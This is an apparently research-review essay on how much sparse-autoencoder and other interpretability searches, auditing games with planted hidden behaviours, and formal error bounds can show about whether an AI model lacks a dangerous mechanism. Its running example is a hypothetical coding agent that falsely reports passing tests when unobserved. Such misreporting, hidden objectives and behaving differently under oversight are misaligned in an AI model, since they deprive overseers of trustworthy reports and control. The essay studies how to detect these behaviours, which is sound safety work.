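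The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue. This tool needed no access to the audited model's internals.

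Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them.

Autoencoders did help with some behaviours. In one group of models, the auditor detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. With several other tools, the auditor detected the opposition in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

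A search can also fail after the surrogate supplies the right clue. For the models that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was hard-coding its answers. The strength of a null result therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the person or program that interprets the features.

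### Hidden rules about oversight

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool reveals from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each prompt listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included the level of oversight and whether logging was on. Such a rule could be very close to the coding agent's.

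An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. In some runs it also saw one internal tool's output for the same ten cases. The table gives the auditor's accuracy on models that had learned not to explain their decisions and on models that had learned to give a false explanation.

| What the auditor saw | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 75.0% |
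| Decisions and autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and a circuit traced with transcoders | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Decisions and gradient-based relevance scores | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Only the gradient-based tools, which estimate how strongly each fact influences the answer and don't require a surrogate, helped consistently. Neither surrogate gave a reliable gain.

The auditor might have used the tools badly, so Zhong and colleagues also tested directly whether the tools' scores distinguished the facts a model used from those it ignored. Gradient-based scores had an AUROC above 0.79, while autoencoder scores were at chance. An autoencoder can evidently show that a prompt mentions logging without showing whether logging affects the decision.

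Both suites may understate what a surrogate can do, because the researchers used public autoencoders and transcoders built for the Llama and Gemma models as they were before the behaviours were planted. A dictionary trained on the altered model might include features that the older one lacks. The team investigating the coding agent could train its surrogate on the agent, which would be more expensive but might make the search more sensitive.

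### From a success rate to the weight of a null result

As before, a null result multiplies the odds that a mechanism is present by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. For the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, s is 0.58. Measuring f requires models without the behaviour. For example, one could count how often the auditor guesses "flattery" for models that have a different hidden behaviour. Setting f to zero gives the null result the most weight it can have.

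Suppose that 100 of 1,000 coding agents misreport their work when nobody is checking, and that the audit detects this as often as it detected the planted behaviours. It finds 58 of the 100 and misses 42. If it has no false positives, it also clears all 900 honest agents, so 42 of the 942 agents it clears misreport their work. A null result therefore lowers the probability that an agent misreports its work from 10% to about 4.5%. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the probability would fall only to 4.9%.

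The same calculation gives very different results for other rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report. The last column assumes a prior of 10% and no false alarms.

| Audit | Success rate | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average of all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
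| Chat alone, models that withhold information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 0.7% |
| Chat alone, models that defer to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 7.5% |

The last two rows use the same auditor with the same tools, but a null result is strong evidence against the habit of protecting animals and weak evidence against the habit of deferring to users. Someone who applied the overall rate of 35.5% to both habits would get 6.7% for each, which is almost ten times too high for the first and a little too low for the second. The company needs to know which row its agent's false reports would resemble, and it can't learn this from an average over 14 unrelated behaviours.

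These rates also describe the whole audit, not the surrogate's contribution to it. If an auditor succeeds about equally often with and without an autoencoder, finding nothing with one is about as strong evidence of absence as finding nothing through chat alone. Listing the autoencoder in a safety report would then make the audit look more thorough without strengthening that evidence.

Establishing a high sensitivity takes many tests. Lowering a prior of 10% to 0.1%, for example, requires a sensitivity of 99.1%. If the sensitivity is s, the chance of finding n independent mechanisms in a row is sⁿ. To be 95% confident that s is above 0.991, a team would have to find 332 different planted mechanisms without missing one. An auditor that found all 14 behaviours in one attempt each would show, with the same confidence, only that its sensitivity is above about 81%. These figures also assume that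 the planted mechanisms are a fair sample of the kind the team fears.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because researchers often create them by narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small range of text), which can leave obvious traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful way to audit a model trained to keep a word secret. The auditor looks at which concepts are active just as the model begins its reply and picks out any that don't appear in the conversation. This finds the secret word but reveals nothing about how the model keeps it secret.

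Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a mechanism affects whether a search finds it. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor using it identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the models trained directly.

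They also trained other models to imitate these models' answers, and sensitivity fell to 16.3% for the imitators. It was only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Sensitivity differed this much even though the researchers matched how often the models showed the quirk. If the prior probability that a quirk is present is 10%, a null result lowers it to 6.1% at 41.1% sensitivity, but only to 9.5% at 5.6% sensitivity. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

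One explanation Szablewski and colleagues offer is that direct training uses unnaturally written text, which leaves a trace in the model. An imitator learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't acquire that trace. A habit that develops during the coding agent's normal training might not leave one either. Consistent with this, models that learned a quirk as part of a realistic training stage were often among the hardest to audit.

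But planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They used DPO, which did less damage than the original method, to retrain 80 of the models with hidden rules. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations directly into words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in models whose general ability recovered most. Among 19 models with the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues designed, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, so something other than the damage may explain them.

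A natural mechanism could also be easier to find if nobody trained the model to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, but the coding agent may have had no such training. Its developers could still have accidentally trained it to hide its habit, for instance by penalising it whenever it admitted to a false report.

Instead of planting a behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues searched a model's answers to ordinary prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Researchers can measure the effect of such an edit directly, so it can serve as the answer key for testing tools that examine a model's internals.

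In the test, an AI predictor saw a conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two models, and predictors from three companies gave the same overall result. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

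Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool did better in auditing games because a planted quirk often shows up as an active concept unrelated to the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The coding agent's habit would probably be of the second kind. An active "code review" feature is unsurprising when the prompt mentions a reviewer, and the dangerous part is what the agent does with that information.

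This test is a limited measure of sensitivity. The predictor was explaining behaviour that somebody had already noticed, not looking for a hidden mechanism. It could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against interventions like those in the Dallas example, where surrogates have been most convincing.

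Auditors in a game also know that there is something to find. The auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues built has to give ten guesses at the end, however weak its evidence, whereas a team auditing a real agent can decide that a puzzling feature means nothing and stop looking. But the real team may know which behaviour it fears, and looking for one behaviour, such as false test reports, is easier than working out which of all possible bad habits a model has.

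### Using an imperfect measurement

Despite these limits, planted mechanisms are still useful for judging a search of the coding agent. When the company decides whether to release the agent, it has to give a null result some weight, and without measurements it would be guessing how much. If the search finds few planted mechanisms, the company at least has a reason not to rely on it.

Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that a tool that fails in their setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, because their rules are simple and the setting favours the auditor. This is plausible for the autoencoder scores, which contained no detectable information about which facts mattered. The argument is weaker for tools like the logit lens, because Wang and colleagues found that its results on the same models varied with how much general ability the models had kept.

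The team can also make its own test more realistic. It could plant false reporting in many copies of the coding agent, using several training methods, including imitation. It should check that these copies still resemble the original in their general abilities and ordinary answers, as Wang and colleagues recommend. It could then mix in copies that have had only harmless extra training, without telling the auditors which are which. The auditors would no longer know that there was something to find, and the team could count how often they raised an alarm over a copy with nothing planted in it. The team would need to re-test before counting such an alarm as false, because the original agent might already have had the habit.

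Suppose the search's success rate ranged from 20% to 60% across training methods, with almost no false alarms. A null result on the real agent would lower a prior of 10% to between 4.3% and 8.2%. If a natural habit is at least as hard to find as the easiest planted one, the search detects it at most 60% of the time, so the null result can't lower the probability below 4.3%. To claim a lower figure, the team would need a reason to think the natural habit is easier to find than any of the planted ones, and more tests on planted habits can't provide that reason.

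## What a proof of absence would require

Even after planting false reporting in a hundred copies of the coding agent, a team won't know how likely its search of the real agent is to miss the real habit. A certificate of absence is a proof that no input in a stated set triggers a stated behaviour, so it would remove that chance for every input in the set. Computer scientists have proved statements of this kind about ordinary programs for decades. Their work shows why a surrogate doesn't provide such a proof, and what someone would have to add to the surrogate to get one.

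### Over-approximation and under-approximation

In 1976 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". O'Hearn (2020) quotes him when introducing incorrectness logic, a formal system for proving that a program has an error. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so people who want to prove the absence of bugs reason about a simplified model that covers many inputs at once.

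What we can prove about a program from a model of it depends on how the model's behaviours relate to the program's. An over-approximation includes everything the program can do and possibly more, while an under-approximation includes only things the program can do and may omit some.

Suppose a program accepts a whole number from 0 to 10 and squares it. The statement "the output lies between 0 and 100" is an over-approximation. If an output of 150 would cause a crash, this statement proves that the crash never happens, and nobody has to run the program. If an output of 50 would cause a crash, the statement leads to a false alarm, since 50 is in that range but isn't the square of a whole number. Running the program once, on 3, gives an under-approximation containing the single output 9. If 9 causes a crash, the bug is real, but if it doesn't, any of the other ten inputs could still cause one.

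Bruni and Gori (2024) present the same trade-off in their lectures on program analysis. Over-approximation can guarantee that errors are absent but inevitably raises false alarms, while under-approximation finds bugs without false alarms. In O'Hearn's logic, a statement about a program describes a subset of the final states the program can reach, so every error in that subset occurs in some real run.

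In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) start with a coarse over-approximation and use any false alarms it produces, which they call "spurious" counterexamples, to refine the model. In the squaring program, we can respond to the false alarm about 50 by splitting the inputs in two. Inputs from 0 to 7 give outputs from 0 to 49, and inputs from 8 to 10 give outputs from 64 to 100. Neither range contains 50, so the refined model proves that the crash can't happen.

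Training makes a learned surrogate resemble the network only on average, so the surrogate by itself proves neither the presence nor the absence of a dangerous mechanism. Re-testing a finding in the original network can prove presence. Proving absence requires turning the surrogate into an over-approximation by putting a margin around each of its outputs that is wide enough to contain the network's output.

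### The condition on the surrogate's error

Let X be the set of inputs that the proof should cover. Suppose somebody has proved that, for every x in X,

‖f(x) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ

where f(x) is the agent's output, s(x) is the surrogate's, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any one number of the output. The proof also needs a harm score h, which turns an output into a number, and a threshold τ at which the company counts the output as harmful. Finally, it needs a limit on how fast h can change. If h never changes by more than L times the change in the output, L is a Lipschitz constant of h.

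For the coding agent, X might contain prompts in which three tests failed and the report so far reads "The tests have". A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The harm score could be the logit of "passed" minus the logit of "failed". If each logit can be off by at most δ, their difference can be off by at most 2δ, so L is 2.

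Now suppose that h(s(x)) is below τ − Lδ for every x in X. Then

h(f(x)) ≤ h(s(x)) + Lδ < (τ − Lδ) + Lδ = τ

and the agent's harm score stays below the threshold on all of X. With L = 2, δ = 0.3 and τ = 1, the surrogate's score has to stay below 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the surrogate gives "passed" a logit of 2.0 and "failed" a logit of 1.7, its score is 0.3. In the worst case the agent's logits are 2.3 and 1.4, for a score of 0.9, which is still below the threshold. But if the surrogate's score is 0.5, the agent's could be as high as 1.1, and the proof fails even if the agent is in fact honest.

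A larger δ makes the condition harder to meet. The surrogate's score must stay below 0 at δ = 0.5 and below −3 at δ = 2. To stay below −3, the surrogate must assign "failed" more than 20 times the probability of "passed" on every prompt in X.

This condition must hold on every prompt, which makes it much stricter than any fidelity score. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses random samples to bound a model's average loss, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) bounds the probability that a simplified network and its original give different answers. Neither kind of bound rules out a large error on a rare input.

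The team must also prove that the surrogate's own harm score stays low throughout X. This is another universal claim, although it concerns a model built to be readable. The proof can only cover harms that the score captures. For example, a score that compares "passed" with "failed" would miss an agent that wrote "No problems found".

### Dormant mechanisms

A successful proof rules out a behaviour on X but not the mechanism for it. The agent's mechanism for false reports could stay inactive on X, for example if every prompt in X mentions a reviewer. It could also be active throughout X while another part of the network outweighs it. If one part of the agent raises the harm score by 3 and another lowers it by 5, the reports are honest, but further training that weakens the second part could make them false.

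Proofs about circuits have the same limit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image models that provably match the full network over a region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given one. They feed the same input to the network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit stays fixed. A verifier, software that proves properties of neural networks, then bounds the difference between the two outputs. They report that circuits chosen by testing on samples can stop matching the network after even an infinitesimal change to the input.

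One of their toy examples shows how little such a match can reveal about the rest of a network. It has two on-off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, v₁ to v₆. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂. Component v₁ copies x₂, so it reproduces the network's output on every input by itself. But v₂ computes x₁ and v₄ computes x₁ XOR x₂. The XOR of these two is also x₂, so the pair also reproduces the output on every input, without v₁. Someone could therefore correctly prove that v₁ is enough without learning anything about v₂ and v₄.

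In the same way, a proof that a harmless circuit reproduces the coding agent's reports on a set of inputs X would show that the rest of the agent, taken together, makes almost no difference to the reports on those inputs. The rest could still contain a circuit that produces false reports on other inputs. The proof would rule out such a circuit only if X contained every input that could trigger it, including prompts nobody has thought of.

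### How small errors grow with depth

Proving a small δ for a deep network is difficult because each layer can amplify the errors of the layers before it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes this as a recursion. If the surrogate's error before a layer is at most ε, and the layer amplifies differences by a factor of at most K, the error after the layer is at most

Kε + η

where η is the new error that the surrogate makes in imitating this layer.

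Suppose that every layer adds an error of 0.01 and amplifies earlier errors 1.5 times. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.025 after two and 0.0475 after three. After ten layers it is

0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + … + 1.5⁹) = 0.01 × (1.5¹⁰ − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 1.13

With L = 2 and τ = 1, the surrogate's harm score would then have to stay below about −1.27. The result depends enormously on the amplification factor:

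| Layers | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 66 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3,835 |

These are worst cases, in which every error points in the direction that later layers amplify most. Real errors usually cancel in part, but a proof can't assume this until somebody has shown why they cancel.

Experiments on transformers show how far the worst case can be from the usual case. Ordinary attention has no finite amplification factor that holds for all inputs, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture and kept the weights small during training. They could then calculate a bound on the whole network's amplification from the bounds of its parts. A network with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared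 with 39.4% for an ordinary one. When they loosened the constraints enough to match the ordinary network's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, that network's largest activation was only 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary network. Newhouse and colleagues combined the bounds in a simple way. Tighter methods exist, but calculating the smallest valid bound exactly is computationally hard.

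### Verified bounds for single layers

Ladner and Althoff avoid some of this growth by treating one layer at a time. Their 2026 study gives what they believe are the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models, but it also shows that such guarantees are far from covering the coding agent.

They first measured how stable a surrogate's features are when the wording changes. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings from each, and paraphrased the text before it. The mildest paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a stronger one replaced all the content words, and in the strongest a language model rewrote the sentence. At each layer they recorded the activations at the chosen word and put a box around them, running from the lowest to the highest value recorded in each dimension. An optimisation procedure then searched the box for the point where the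 surrogate's 20 most active features differed most from those on the original sentence.

For the sparse autoencoders of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, the overlap averaged over the layers was 0.37 after one synonym substitution and 0.13 after a full rewrite. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so these values mean about 11 and 5 shared features out of 20. GPT-2's transcoders were the most stable, with overlaps of 0.79 and 0.54, or about 18 and 14 features. Surrogates for four other models, with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, fell within this range.

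In their leading example, someone asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concern biology. At another point in the box, features for subjects such as professional accountability and research methods replace all four in the top eight. A safety auditor who read only those features would see no reason to refuse the request.

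This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ladner and Althoff used synonyms, such as "somebody" for "someone", to define the box and then searched inside it for a point that suppressed the biological features, but they don't show that any real sentence produces the activations at that point. Not all changes in the features are errors in the surrogate either, since GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. A proof, however, must cover every point in the box unless somebody shows that no input reaches it.

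Next they tried to prove how closely the surrogate matches the network. They call a surrogate δ-equivalent to a layer on a box if, at every point in the box, each number in the surrogate's output is within δ of the network's. They compare a transcoder's output with the MLP's, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with the activations themselves.

To find such a δ, they join the layer and its surrogate into a single network that computes the difference between them, and send the whole box of inputs through it. The linear steps are easy to compute for an entire set. At each nonlinear step, the verifier replaces the curve with a straight line and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. The resulting set contains every difference that can occur, and possibly some that can't. If it fits between −δ and δ in every coordinate, δ is a proven bound. The verifier then tries smaller values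 of δ, while an optimisation procedure searches for the largest difference it can find. The true worst case lies between that difference and the smallest proven bound.

At the first layer of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the median worst-case error of the sparse autoencoder is between 0.06 and 0.23 for single-synonym boxes and between 0.19 and 1.9 for full rewrites. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified bound is below 1, which is about as large as the changes that altered inputs cause in GPT-2's own activations. The bounds get much worse in later layers. The largest errors that the optimisation procedure found also grew, so the verifier's overestimation of the error isn't the only reason.

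Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the set of differences. This lowered the median verified bound by about 90%, but the new median was still about 50, and for a quarter of the test sentences the bound was above 800. If the error in the coding agent's logits were 50, the surrogate's harm score would have to stay below −99, so the surrogate would have to assign "failed" about 10⁴³ times the probability of "passed".

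Although retraining improved the bounds over wide regions, it made them worse close to the original sentence. In a separate test with very small boxes, which extended only 0.01 in each direction, the median bound was 11 for the original autoencoder and 30 for the retrained one. The retrained autoencoder was easier to read, though, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74.

The same calculations show which features are certain to stay among the 20 most active when the wording changes. The verifier computes the range of values each feature can take within the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features passed this test. Because the retrained surrogate follows GPT-2 more closely, Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the instability to GPT-2.

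None of these guarantees covers a whole model. If the verifier tracks a set of prompts through every layer, its enclosures usually become too loose to be useful, and a large model may be too big to check at once. Ladner and Althoff therefore drew each box around activations they had recorded. They proved what happens inside the boxes, but not that other paraphrases of the same sentence stay inside them.

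Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by verifying each block of the model separately and then showing that each block maps its box into the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this, and enlarging them would greatly increase the bound. When they widened boxes of a uniform size from 0.1 to 0.5 in each direction, the median bound rose from 95 to about 18,000, even with autoencoders retrained for each size. They hope that better verifiers and retraining the language model itself to be more robust will help.

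Even a complete chain of boxes would cover only inputs near the chosen sentences, and the coding agent has to handle other prompts too. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful surrogate can still be incomplete, because it may have too few features to represent something unsafe. An error that stays large despite retraining could be a sign of this.

### Proofs that use an explanation

If worst-case bounds are loose because the verifier doesn't account for how the parts of a network work together, an explanation of the network might tighten them. Compact proofs, the method Wu and colleagues used to test explanations of group operations, are based on this idea. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a small transformer that outputs the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

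There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all of them. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible. Here the explanation is that the network's only attention head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on their accuracy:

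| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for bounding sums more tightly | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the computation. It shows that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, but their guarantees are weaker.

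The loss comes from what the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values reduce accuracy most. One of the short proofs approximated only the direct path from input to output, which contributes almost nothing to the answer. The guaranteed accuracy was 63% with a careful bound on the approximation error, but 0.0003% with a cruder bound on the same error.

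Small unexplained errors in several places are worse still. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, which a single pattern approximates with little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that estimates of what typically happens could replace worst-case assumptions, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

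The part of a sparse autoencoder's error that Engels and colleagues call dark matter would cause the same problem in a proof about the coding agent. Until someone explains what this error does, the proof has to assume that all of it could contribute to dangerous behavior.

A guaranteed accuracy is also weaker than a proof of absence. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the network could do anything on those. The method works for any definable score, so it could in principle show that a network never gives a certain output, but only if the guarantee reached exactly 100%.

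*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier explanations of these networks either treated the MLP as a black box or listed its output for every input, which takes no less work than running the network on every input.

People had to write the proof for each of these small tasks by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one shared list of features. The proof follows the recursion given earlier, and much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only about 30% of the total size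 of the features' contributions. An extra penalty in training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but don't guarantee anything about the full model.

### Running the surrogate in place of the network

All these methods are meant to limit what the remainder can do. A more drastic option is to remove it by running the surrogate instead of the original network. Some interpretability researchers have argued that if a surrogate captured 99.9% of a model, one could run just that part, and a deception circuit in the other 0.1% would never run. The surrogate could do the original's work or serve as a trusted monitor of more powerful models. In the condition above, s replaces f, so δ is zero and the surrogate's harm score only has to stay below τ.

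The company would then have to accept losing whatever the surrogate can't do. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give some of the best measurements of this loss. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 main weight matrices into a sum of pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write to one other direction. Anything the pieces don't capture goes into a leftover term. A separate network predicts which pieces matter for each token. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position.

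Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the leftover term and ran the pieces alone. They compared the loss with the original model's loss at earlier stages of its training, which gives the share of the training computation that each version is worth:

| What runs | Loss | Share of original training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces that matter, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
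| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

With all its pieces running, the surrogate is nearly as good as the original, but thousands of pieces act at every token and nobody can follow what they do together. When only the few hundred relevant pieces run, a person could in principle read the computation, but the surrogate is only about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training. This still compares well with the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which replaced only one layer and also reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size, and nobody has shown how much performance would be lost in a model as large as a commercial coding agent.

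A proof about the original model can't ignore the other pieces, as a further test shows. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose weakening changed the model's output most. After 20 search steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.8. After 160 steps it was 25, which means that the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, since some of these combinations may never matter in practice. But a worst-case proof would have to allow for them until somebody ruled them out.

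Removing the remainder also doesn't make what is left safe. The surrogate could still produce the false reports through features with harmless labels, and even if people understood every rule separately, thousands of sensible rules could combine into a policy that nobody expected. Even with δ set to zero, the team still has to prove the other half, that the surrogate's harm score stays below the threshold on every input in X. Results from cryptography also limit what any inspection of a model can guarantee.

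The surrogate may also have faults of its own, so the company would have to test it as a new model. The parts it leaves out could include some that prevented dishonest behavior in the original. If the company trained it further to recover the lost ability, that training could create new structure that nobody has examined.

A weak surrogate could be more useful as a monitor. Checking a report against a test log takes less ability than writing the software, so a readable model might catch many false reports even if it programmed poorly. But the original agent would still do the work, with its remainder intact, and the company would rely on the monitor to notice a false report after the agent had written it.

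## Which safety conclusions each kind of result supports

The company that built the coding agent has to decide whether to release it, almost certainly without a proof. It may have a suspicious feature in a surrogate, a mechanism that investigators confirmed in the agent, or a search that found nothing. The table shows what each result would allow the company to claim about false reports, and what it could do based on that claim.

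| Result | What the company may assert | What it may not assert | Decision the result can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding in the surrogate that nobody has re-tested | The surrogate contains a possible mechanism for false reports | The agent has this mechanism | Investigate, and hold the release during the re-test |
| A finding confirmed in the agent | The agent has a mechanism that causes false reports on the tested prompts | The agent has no other such mechanism, or retraining will remove this one | Delay and retrain |
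| A null result of unknown sensitivity | This search found no mechanism in the parts it covered | The agent is unlikely to have one | Investigate further by other methods |
| A null result of measured sensitivity | A mechanism like the planted ones is now less likely, by an amount one can calculate | The agent has no mechanism, or has none of a different kind | Deploy with monitoring, if the remaining risk is low enough |
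| A proved bound on a stated set of inputs | No input in the set triggers a false report, as the harm score defines it | The mechanism is absent, or other inputs are safe | Deploy for inputs in the set, if something blocks all others |

The last row is hypothetical for a commercial coding agent, because nobody can yet prove a small enough error bound for a whole model of that size.

### Acting on a finding

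An unchecked finding justifies little more than a re-test. In the earlier example with invented rates, the search flagged 85 networks, and 45 of them were clean. A company that retrained every flagged network would spend more than half its effort on clean ones, and the extra training could introduce new faults. A re-test needs only some prompts and an intervention, so it makes sense to hold the release until it is done, even if the alarm is probably false.

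A confirmed finding is much stronger, but it still depends on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers must disclose these assumptions. In the agent's case, one might be that suppressing a feature doesn't push the agent into a state it would never otherwise reach.

Confirming that a mechanism exists also does not establish how often it acts. If the agent falsifies a third of its unsupervised reports, the company should clearly delay the release and retrain it. If the agent does so only on a prompt that no customer would write, the company might reasonably release it and fix the problem later.

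Once the company has retrained the agent, it again needs evidence that the dangerous mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety report which concludes that developers have completely removed a deceptive circuit, when a backup pathway emerged after the removal. The company can run the original witness on the retrained agent. If the agent gives the false report again, the repair has failed, but the company still needs a new search even if it doesn't.

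### How to word a null result

Barez and colleagues propose that when a search finds nothing, researchers should state which parts of the network they searched instead of claiming that it has no deception circuit. For example, they might report that they looked only at the tenth of nodes and edges that scored highest for attribution, and found no such circuit there.

For the coding agent, the company might report that it used a sparse autoencoder at one layer, examined the 2,000 features with the largest effect on 5,000 coding prompts, and found no mechanism for false reports among them. This is clumsier than "the agent does not deceive", but readers can see that the search left out the other layers, the weaker features and every prompt unlike those 5,000.

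A search's coverage doesn't determine its sensitivity. A search can cover every feature in a surrogate and still miss the mechanism because the features' labels look harmless. It might also find most mechanisms by covering only the tenth of features with the largest effects, if mechanisms tend to involve those features. The company should therefore report both how much the search covered and how many planted mechanisms it found.

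If nobody has measured the search's sensitivity, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the prior probability of a dangerous mechanism was 10%, the probability after a null result could then be anywhere from 0% to 10%, even if the search never raised false alarms. The company can say that the search gave it no new reason for concern, but it can't justify a risk estimate below 10%.

The same problem continues after release. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. If a feature stops tracking its concept on a new kind of input, a monitor built on that feature stops raising alerts without reporting an error, so its output looks the same as when nothing is wrong. They recommend tracking the tools' performance on live data and testing them with inputs designed to make them fail. The company could also periodically insert known false reports into the monitored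 traffic and count how many the monitor catches.

### Hopes for a reliable examination

Amodei (2025), the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that searches inside a model will eventually be much more sensitive than this. He wants developers to be able to give a model a "brain scan" that has a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. They would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again. He expects such tests to become a key part of how companies decide to deploy their most capable models.

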